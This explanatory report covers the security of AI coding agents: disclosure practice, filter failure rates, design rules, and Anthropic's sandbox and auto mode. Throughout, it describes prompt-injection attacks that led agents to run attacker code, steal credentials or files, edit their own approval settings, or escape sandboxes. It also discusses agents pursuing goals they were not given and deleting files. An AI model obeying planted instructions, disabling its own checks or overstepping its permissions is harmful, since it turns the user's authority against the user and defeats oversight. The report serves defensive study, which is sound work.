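Duffield (2026) works through a harder case in *Escaping the Trifecta*. A company's agent starts whenever someone escalates a bug ticket, and it usually responds with a pull request (a proposed code change). To find the bug's cause, it needs production data (records from the live system) and web search, for example to look up another company's error message. The production data is private, web searches send text outside the company, and both the data and the search results can contain text from strangers.

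Without private data, the agent would have to test its ideas on invented records. It could still fix a bug that anyone can reproduce, but probably not one that depends on a single malformed record in the live database.

Removing untrusted content would limit the agent more, because it would lose web search, tickets written by customers and every database field that customers can fill in. When Cursor's makers responded to the "rotten apple" attack by recommending trusted sources only, Willison called this "pretty difficult".

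Cutting off outside communication usually limits the agent least. It would lose web search, but Duffield points out that the model has probably already learned most of what it would look up, though it wouldn't know about an error introduced by last week's software update. The company would also have to find every way data could get out. In an attack on the database service Supabase, the agent posted stolen data in the attacker's support ticket, and in an attack on the note-taking app Notion, it put the data in a search query. So the bug-fixing agent also shouldn't be able to answer customers' tickets without review.

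Duffield tries to keep most of the agent's usefulness by dividing the work into two phases. The agent begins with web search but no production data. As soon as it needs to query production data, it loses the search tool. It may have read a malicious page by then, but it can no longer send anything to the page's author. If it needs to search again, a person must review its context and approve a return to the first phase. Duffield considers this a small burden because such agents need some human feedback anyway.

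His design has gaps, some of which he points out himself. A ticket may contain private data, so whoever escalates it has to remove anything sensitive. The codebase is private too, and the company must decide whether the agent can see it while searching. The design also doesn't stop a malicious page from influencing the code the agent writes later, so whoever reviews the pull request has to catch that.

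### Why 95% is a failing grade

Several companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of prompt injections, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Willison called 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security, and three months later he said the same of 99%.

If a filter misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

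| Share missed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Against a 95% filter, an attacker has a better than even chance after 14 attempts.

This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others, which often isn't true of real attacks. A filter that blocks a message once will probably block the same message again, so repeating it helps the attacker less than the calculation implies. The 5–6% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts is below the 9.5% in the table for a 0.1% miss rate. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do far better than the table's figures, so the 6,000 failed emails are weak evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

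*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 people in a contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

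Not every attacker can adapt. In a Hacker News thread about the post, also called *New prompt injection papers*, the user QuadmasterXLII notes that someone who plants instructions on a web page often can't see the agents that read it. An attacker can learn from a system that does the same job all day, such as an automated drive-through order-taker.

The Economist suggested that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge-builders, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in extra strength. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agrees but rejects the approach for security because an attacker, unlike poor iron, will look for the 1% of cases in which a defence fails.

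### Fixed limits and filters

Willison therefore prefers deterministic limits, which give the same answer every time and don't rely on a model's judgement. A list of permitted commands is deterministic too, but it checks a command's text rather than its effects. The data company Snowflake let its Cortex agent run `cat`, a command that prints files, without approval. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a README that made the agent run `cat` with a nested command, which downloaded and ran the attacker's program. A sandbox that blocked unknown addresses would have stopped the download however the command was written.

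Deterministic rules can have holes as well. Claude's chat app could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had opened. That blocks the trick however it is worded, whereas a trained filter might miss a reworded version.

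Filters can still be useful as one layer among several. David C puts deterministic limits first, but he also recommends monitoring and techniques that make injection harder. These complement each other because an attacker who needs more attempts leaves more failed actions for defenders to notice. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks independently would together miss only 0.25%. But the same text may well fool two language models, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

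Willison has said that a detector that isn't 100% reliable is "not a useful security defense at all". That seems too strong, because a filter that misses 5% of attacks could still reduce the number that reach a well-built sandbox, though it shouldn't be the only protection for a payroll database. He has since accepted that Anthropic's auto mode, which relies on a model, is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

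### "Living dangerously with Claude"

Willison also enjoys running agents with as few restrictions as possible. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) records a talk he gave in October 2025 to a San Francisco meetup of coding-agent enthusiasts. The audience cheered when he said they should always run Claude Code in YOLO mode, but not when he then said they should never do it.

To argue for YOLO mode, Willison showed three projects he had completed in the previous 48 hours. In one, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a new text-recognition model to run on awkward hardware. He gave it three more prompts and had breakfast while it worked. In another, it got a 2001 program for counting lines of code running in a web browser. He called these projects "side quests", work he was curious about but would not have made a priority.

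He argued against YOLO mode because of the risk of prompt injection, which he illustrated with a bug report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He told the audience to assume that anyone who can get text into an agent's prompt controls what it does next. His solution was to run the agent in a sandbox, ideally on someone else's computer. He said that controlling file access was easy, but controlling network access was "really hard".

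Willison can accept more risk than many professional developers because most of his code is open source, so an agent working on it has little private data to leak. When an agent needs credentials, he limits what those credentials allow. In September 2025, he wrote that for one experiment he had given Claude Code a key to a separate hosting account with a $5 budget.

The talk shows how one unusually well-informed user weighs the risk, in front of an audience that already liked these tools. Even the speaker, who coined the term "prompt injection", finds constant approval too burdensome. A commenter in *Living Dangerously with Claude* (2025), the Hacker News thread about the talk, said that Cursor users already ran their agents without it by default.

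### How others revised the rule

Nine days after that post, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the trifecta. It also drew on a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta says that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

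- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. In one of its examples, published almost three months before Duffield's post, an agent uses the internet first and can no longer communicate externally once it starts using internal systems.

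"Changes state" covers actions such as overwriting a file or altering a database. Willison welcomed the addition because his rule covered only the theft of data. He noticed, however, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", and argued that it could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B included any system that mattered to the user's security, so an agent without B could change only unimportant things. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

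An attack on the coding agent Cline shows how hard it can be to recognise a sensitive system. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports, in a job that had no access to the keys for publishing new versions. Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent install a package that planted malicious files in a cache. The publishing job, which had the keys, used the same cache. An anonymous attacker exploited this weakness to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the cache counted as a sensitive system (B), but the developers could recognise that only if they realised the two jobs shared it.

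Other practitioners doubt that agents can be useful under the rule. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. In the thread about Willison's post, ares623 suggests that most people want all three capabilities and that an overworked supervisor will approve everything. Another user, ArcHound, worries that managers will treat a simple rule as a reason to drop other precautions. Meta itself describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

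David C favours a different rule, which came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would stop a stranger's email from making an agent steal or delete files. But the extra safety would make some agents less useful, since Duffield's agent could no longer look at other customers' records after reading one customer's ticket.

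OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests but doesn't try to block malicious instructions. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at higher risk and made ChatGPT less useful. Anthropic has been more confident in its models. None of 720 test attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic then wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wants more independent evidence.

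### Damage without an attacker

An agent can destroy a database without sending any data out, so the trifecta doesn't cover accidental damage. Meta says its Rule of Two doesn't protect against agents' mistakes either. One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change production systems, satisfies the rule but could still delete the wrong records. Willison quotes a statement about an investigation into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files.

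Neither rule addresses a model that pursues an aim its user never gave it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". It could collect data and credentials through a series of permitted steps, none of which would trigger an alarm. Microsoft describes a milder case in which an agent works as designed but takes steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions are too broad or its limits unclear.

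Keeping strangers' text away from such agents wouldn't help, because that text isn't the cause of the problem. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

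## The Month of AI Bugs and the tradition of public disclosure

The public mostly learns about flaws in coding agents from people who attack named products and publish the results. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger did this almost every day in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. Rehberger has set up several offensive security teams, which attack an organisation's systems so that it can fix them, and he writes about AI on his blog, Embrace the Red. According to *Month of AI Bugs (August 2025)*, an online summary, he modelled the series on the Month of Browser Bugs and similar campaigns by earlier security researchers.

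Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the campaign's home page, gives two aims: to make people more aware of prompt injection and the danger of relying on a model's output, and to draw attention to unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action". The fixed month helped with the second aim because Rehberger could warn a slow vendor weeks ahead that he would publish in August.

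### Who fixed the flaws

Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on 15 named products, including Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Jules. Four of the posts are about Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Rehberger's later paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports "over two dozen" previously unknown flaws.

He reported flaws privately to vendors before publishing them. Vendors that hadn't fixed their flaws by publication had usually known about them for about three months or more. The table gives the record for eight products, with all dates in 2025 unless otherwise stated.

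| Product | Reported | What had happened by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | May 26 | Fixed by June 6 |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | July 5 | Fixed on July 17 |
| Kiro (AWS) | July 15 | Fixed by August 5 |
| OpenHands (All-Hands AI) | March 13 | No fix after nearly five months |
| Devin (Cognition) | April 6 | Acknowledged within days, then no answers for about four months |
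| Jules (Google) | May 26 | No fix, although Google had known of the underlying problem since February 2024 |
| Cline | May 29 | No fix and no discussion of one |
| Manus (Butterfly Effect) | June 1 | Some correspondence, but no clear commitment to a fix |

Rehberger (2025) notes in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a talk that December, that OpenAI also fixed a leak in ChatGPT and that Microsoft patched GitHub Copilot in its monthly security update on August 12. Two other researchers had reported the same Copilot flaw. Such overlap is the usual argument for disclosure deadlines, since an attacker might find the flaw too. According to Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, AWS patched Kiro within three weeks of its release but had no public bug bounty programme.

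Some vendors seem to have stayed silent because nobody opened the reports sent to them. Embrace the Red's *Cline* describes a GitHub page for private security reports that the project did not appear to monitor. After 35 days, Rehberger opened a public ticket to complain. Someone closed it the same day, but nobody discussed a fix. He had also needed a public ticket for OpenHands, whose makers finally answered on the day he published, possibly because he had emailed them the day before, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*. For Manus, he could find only a customer support address, according to Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*.

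This wasn't unusual. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. The security company HiddenLayer (2025), like Rehberger, received no answer when it reported a flaw, in its case in Windsurf. It sent the report on August 1, wrote again two weeks later and published in October.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, suggests another reason for the missing fixes. He thought that fixing most of the open flaws would have made the products much less useful, and he called some of the products "simply insecure as designed". Devin may be an example. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to it and found that it would run whatever a malicious web page told it to. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* contrasts two ways of building a coding agent. A company can start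 with a few functions and human approval, as he thought Anthropic had done with Claude Code, or it can give the agent access to everything "and hope for the best".

Publishing an unpatched flaw also informs attackers. Rehberger justified doing so by arguing that users could protect themselves only if they knew about the flaw. In his post on Cline, he left out the central part of the attack because the attack still worked.

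### The AI Kill Chain

Rehberger calls the pattern behind the worst flaws the AI Kill Chain, a name partly inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta. First, an attacker writes instructions into outside text, such as a bug report or a web page, and the agent treats them as part of its task. The agent then acts as a confused deputy, using its owner's authority on the attacker's behalf. Finally, it runs a tool without asking for approval, so the damage may be done before the developer notices.

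Breaking any of these links stops the attack, but nobody knows how to make a model immune to hostile text, so vendors mostly worked on the last link. AWS changed Amazon Q to require the user's approval before running several commands it had previously treated as harmless. This kind of fix is quick to make and easy to verify, but it adds more permission prompts, which users mostly approve.

Copilot, Amp and Kiro could remove this safeguard themselves, because they could change the settings that determined which actions needed approval without asking the user. Rehberger advised AWS to keep the sensitive settings in the user's profile instead of the project folder. Akita later took a similar precaution by hiding ai-jail's policy file from the agent. Rehberger also pointed out that two agents working on one project can change each other's settings, so protecting each agent's own files from that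 agent isn't enough.

He ended the month with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that combined flaws in four agents and could have spread between developers through shared code. He built in an approval step so that it would spread only in his own tests. Unlike the separate reports, AgentHopper showed that a modest flaw in one product can become more serious when developers who use other products work on the same code.

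### From blog posts to conference talks

Rehberger presented the work at six conferences between August and December 2025, in Taiwan, Thailand, Portugal, the United States, Canada and Germany. The last was the Chaos Communication Congress, the annual meeting of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club (CCC). CCC's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), the programme entry for his talk there, describes vendors' responses as ranging from quick patches to "months of silence, or quiet patching". Quiet patching means repairing a flaw without telling users it existed.

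In the talk, he explained how he had used Claude to look for gaps in Claude Code's list of pre-approved commands. He advised companies to treat agents as potential malicious insiders and to enforce real boundaries around them. The paper followed in February 2026. It attributes the flaws to designers who used a model's output as a security control, isolated their agents poorly or left out human approval. Rehberger has continued to test agents, including Anthropic's auto mode in 2026.

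At the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of the security company Palo Alto Networks gave a talk, *Bad Vibes*, about attacking coding agents "70 times with the same bugs". By the time they made their slides, they had sent vendors at least 81 reports and stopped counting. The table groups the reports by type. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and the figures include CVEs that were reserved but not yet public.

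| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | The agent approves a command as harmless, but the command also runs something else | 26 | 7 |
| File access | The agent changes a file that its software is supposed to protect, such as its own settings | 43 | 9 |
| Sandbox escape | Code inside the sandbox manages to affect the computer outside it | 13 | 1 |

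Each type appeared in many products. The first two often made the third unnecessary, because the vendors' sandboxes covered only the tool that runs commands, not the agent's file tools. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman therefore recommended putting the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, as McCanna and others had been doing at home.

CVE counts are a poor guide to which agent is safest. The slides list ten reports and no CVEs for Codex, and 13 reports and three CVEs for Cursor. The speakers found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and they warned that an agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities.

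Others kept finding similar problems. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, many of which let attackers use a code editor's legitimate features against its user. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covers another set from the Black Hat conference that August.

Conference talks reward researchers for breadth, famous product names and demonstrations that work on stage. The video archive's description of Rehberger's congress talk, CCC's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), names seven of the products he attacked, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Devin. Researchers can also earn some money from vendors. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received about $50,000 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 48 reports that their slides list against those companies' products.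 Researchers also value meeting their peers. In *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger (2026) remembers the Lisbon conference chiefly for the security experts he met there.

A lot of useful work earns much less. The second person to report a flaw usually gets nothing, although the duplicate shows that the flaw is easy to find. *Takedown* (2025) describes 15 reports to makers of coding agents, of which two were duplicates and two led to fixes with CVEs. Vendors regarded some of the other findings as intended behaviour. Willison noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them. A talk about an attack that failed, or about whether last year's fixes still work, is also unlikely to be popular. Accidental damage suits talks poorly too, because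 there is no clever attack to demonstrate.

### "It worked last time"

Rehberger thinks these flaws persist because companies have grown used to them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which Rehberger borrows an idea from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

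Something similar can happen with agents. A company lets its agent run one kind of command without approval. Nothing goes wrong, so it allows several more, then connects the agent to a live system, and eventually nobody reviews the agent's work because "it worked last time". Each step is a small change from the one before, but nobody would have agreed to the final arrangement at the start.

If an agent has completed 1,000 similar sessions without a serious mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3% per session. But this record provides almost no evidence of how well the agent resists attacks, because there may not have been any. Rehberger's argument is therefore much stronger for hijacking than for ordinary mistakes.

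He also accuses vendors of passing the risk to their customers. When he showed that a web page could make an early version of Claude's computer-use feature download and run malware, Anthropic closed his report without a fix, saying its disclaimer already mentioned the risk.

The best reply is that dropping a safeguard isn't deviance if it never worked and the vendor has replaced it with a better one. If users approve nearly every permission prompt, removing the prompts sacrifices little protection, and a sandbox may more than make up for the loss. Google made part of this defence in July 2025, after the security company Tracebit found a flaw in its Gemini CLI coding agent. In a statement reported by SC Media, Google cited the several kinds of sandbox it supported and the red warning that stayed on screen for anyone working without one. Vendors also fixed many of the flaws within weeks, which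 suggests they had not stopped noticing danger. Willison acknowledged in December 2025 that no prompt injection had yet caused headline-making economic harm.

That reply is convincing only for users who have the replacement. Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that is always there. The reassuring record also got worse two months after Willison's post, when someone published an unauthorised release of Cline. Khan had first reported the weakness behind it on January 1 and sent three more messages that went unanswered before publishing it in *Clinejection* that February. Rehberger had found Cline's security reports unattended the previous summer. Normalization of deviance seems a fair description of a vendor like Cline, but not of one that fixes a serious flaw in 11 days.

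### Bug reports and system cards

When an AI lab releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which describes how the lab tested the model and what weaknesses it found. The table compares system cards and similar evaluations with disclosure reports like Rehberger's, though individual documents vary.

| What a reader may want to know | Disclosure report | System card or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
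| What failed? | A named product, often a particular version | A model, often without the software that users run around it |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Often, at least until the vendor fixes the flaw | Seldom, unless the lab releases its test material |
| How often does the attack work? | Rarely stated | A rate over many attempts |
| When did the vendor know, and when did it act? | Usually both dates | Rarely stated |
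| What resisted attack? | Rarely stated | Often included |

A disclosure is most useful when the vendor also publishes its own account. AWS (2025) issued an advisory that cites Rehberger's posts by title and lists the version that fixed each flaw, so developers can check whether their installed version has the fix. Rehberger and AWS both date one of the Amazon Q fixes to July 17. However, according to Rehberger's slides, the advisory came out on October 7, so customers waited almost 12 weeks for the official explanation.

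These documents don't show how likely an attack is to succeed. One working demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but it may have taken many attempts. OpenHands refused Rehberger's first attempts to steal a login token, so he had to reword the request. Evaluations provide better evidence of how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's figures for repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 show how much persistence helps an attacker, which no single bug report could establish.

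Those rates depend on how closely the test resembles a real attack. While testing Claude Code, Rehberger found that Claude sometimes refused to send data to well-known security testing websites, but never refused to send it to an unfamiliar one. An evaluation that relied on recognisable test sites could therefore make a model look safer than it is. Testers would have to vary their methods to detect this, and readers often can't tell from a system card whether they did.

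System cards can warn users about a weakness before anyone demonstrates it. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a single prompt injection that made coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that one vendor's system card had predicted the problem. Anthropic's card acknowledged that the affected feature was not hardened against prompt injection. A careful customer could have acted on that warning, but a system card gives the vendor no deadline to act. Anthropic did not spell out in the product's documentation who was responsible for limiting the agent's permissions until the public demonstration prompted it to.

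Some failures don't fit either format well. Google's Gemini models can follow instructions written in invisible characters. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* traces the problem to a report that Google accepted as a valid bug in February 2024. In December 2025, Rehberger told his audience that Google still hadn't addressed it in the models themselves, and that newer models followed the hidden text more reliably than older ones. By disclosure standards, the bug had been open for 22 months. A lab might instead see it as a tendency to reduce through training, with no single date when it could call the problem fixed. Meanwhile, each product built on Gemini inherited the weakness, whether or not its makers knew.

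*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) argues that prompt injection in coding agents is "not just a model safety issue", and asks vendors for disclosure programmes and transparent patches. Only 18% of the 264 vendors in the policy study explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents, so a researcher who finds a model failure may have to report it before learning whether the vendor considers it a vulnerability.

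## Anthropic's sandbox and auto mode, and the practitioners' reply

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in the chat app claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code and the office agent Claude Cowork. It explained its own security failures as fully as the researchers who report such failures, which vendors rarely do. Anthropic's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. Better training had made failures less likely, but each failure could do more damage. They concluded that a company should limit what an agent can reach before trying to steer its behaviour.

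That view is consistent with Akita's and McCanna's. Yet in August Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a model approves the agent's actions. Willison and Rehberger both warned users not to rely on auto mode.

The main figures in the May account measure quite different things.

| Figure | What Anthropic measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% | Share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approved | How many of the approved actions were dangerous |
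| 84% | Fall in the number of prompts once commands ran in a sandbox | Whether harm fell as well |
| About 83% | Share of overeager actions that auto mode caught, in a set of 52 | How well it copes with an attacker |
| About 0.1%, rising to 5–6% | Share of prompt injections that fooled Claude Opus 4.7 in one attempt, and after 100 adaptive attempts | How much damage a fooled agent could do |
| 24 of 25 | Runs in which Claude obeyed one phishing prompt | How often other phishing prompts would work |

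### From prompts to a sandbox

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge the risk. Users tired of the prompts within weeks, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve. Anthropic published better evidence in August. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were willing to say no when a question seemed worth their time. By June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and many of those rules allowed practically anything.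 A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the commands Claude runs. It limits both file and network access, because an agent with an open network could send out the user's SSH keys, and an agent that could alter any file could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. The sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt on macOS.

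Inside the sandbox, commands can change files only in the project folder and have no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, Claude can run most commands without asking, which explains the 84% fall in permission prompts. But Anthropic left reading unrestricted by default, so an agent can read keys elsewhere on the disk, and only the network limit stops it from sending them out. McCanna's profile hides the keys from the agent.

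Users also have to turn the sandbox on. If it can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. Companies can change a setting to block commands when this happens. McCanna had worried about a very similar failure when he chose to put his sandbox outside the agent.

### A published sandbox and its auditors

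Bubblewrap and Seatbelt existed long before coding agents. Anthropic added a network proxy and a way to configure the limits, and released it all as an open-source tool called the sandbox runtime. It hoped that other companies would use the tool for their own agents and pointed out that outsiders could now audit the boundary.

Outsiders have both reimplemented and used Anthropic's tool. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* is an independent Python version. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* uses Anthropic's tool as the worked example in a guide to confining agents, and Crabbox lets users choose it to sandbox their commands. After reading the May account, Willison thought the tool was mature enough to try properly.

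The auditors found serious bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* credits a user called bendrucker with discovering that the runtime didn't properly enforce its network limit if a policy listed no allowed domains. Sandboxed code could therefore have reached the internet even when someone had left the list empty to block every address. Anthropic had promised in October that the sandbox "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but this was false from the start for users who relied on an empty list.

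Aonan Guan later reported a second flaw in the network limit. According to SecurityWeek, it had been present since October 20, 2025, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* relays Anthropic's account that it had already found the flaw, published the corrected code on March 27, 2026, and shipped it in Claude Code four days later. The dated code change supports Anthropic's claim that it acted first. But Anthropic issued no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes, so customers had to read the runtime's source code to learn about it. Guan had a similar complaint about the earlier flaw, which got a CVE for the runtime but none for Claude Code, the product most people used.

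Anthropic learned from its failures that the standard parts, such as the hypervisor, held up in every product, while the flaws were in the parts its engineers had written themselves. The lesson applies equally to home-made jails. Akita's experience was similar, since bubblewrap enforced the rules he gave it and the mistake was in his list of folders. Some custom parts are unavoidable, though, because someone has to decide what a particular agent needs.

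### A phished employee

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague in a controlled exercise. The email looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic checks the model for actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so the checks had nothing unusual to detect, and the engineers thought a human contractor would have followed it too. They concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

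That is convincing for any check based on the user's intent, but it may be too sweeping for checks in general. By August, auto mode had a rule never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wanted to do this had to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule might have caught some of the 24 thefts, but it still depends on a model recognising the transfer. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 1,000 artificial data thefts, the classifier missed 5.7%.

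The sandbox might not have been enough either. The version described in October lets the user approve a command's connection to an unfamiliar address, and an employee who has just pasted in an attacker's prompt could easily approve it. A limit that the employer sets and the employee can't waive would be safer.

After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

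### A leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 and ran its code in a virtual machine that could contact only a short list of addresses. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's confidential files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist included the address of Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to function, but those servers also accept file uploads. The proxy therefore let the files through without the user's approval.

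Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat app before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but places the flaw in Claude Code rather than the chat app. Anthropic therefore released Cowork with a known leak, to users who were less likely to notice anything wrong. It advised those users to watch for signs of prompt injection, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of people who don't program. The May account describes the leak in Cowork frankly but leaves out the earlier report.

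Anthropic's engineers, who had thought of an allowlist as a list of safe destinations, now describe each entry as a grant of capability, because it gives the agent every function at that address. Lampson would have called the upload function a legitimate channel.

Anthropic fixed the leak with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only requests to Anthropic's servers that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's account key no longer works there. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Anthropic could build this filter because it knew its own service thoroughly. A developer who allows a code-sharing site would need a comparable filter for that site, and would probably have to write it.

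Anthropic also changed where Cowork's agent runs. At first the agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant it an exception, but Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and left only the code it runs inside, the arrangement Willison later chose for his prototypes. The company judged that this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controlled the code's access to files and the network.

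### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called auto mode, which appeared in March 2026, "a middle path" between approving every step and skipping permissions. Most of an agent's actions don't go through auto mode's classifier. Claude can read files, search code and edit the project without a check, since version control makes the edits easy to review. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

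It does so in two stages. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic found that the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions getting through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, as its users had been doing with their approvals.

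The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans that content and warns the agent about apparent prompt injections. After the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

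The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix that. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

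Anthropic also said that auto mode would be much safer for someone who had switched off all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every one.

### The case for a new default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the following week. It justified the change by arguing that few users read approval prompts carefully. In the trial with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode would have allowed. Another 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

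The commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to classify than the ambiguous cases in the set of 52, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

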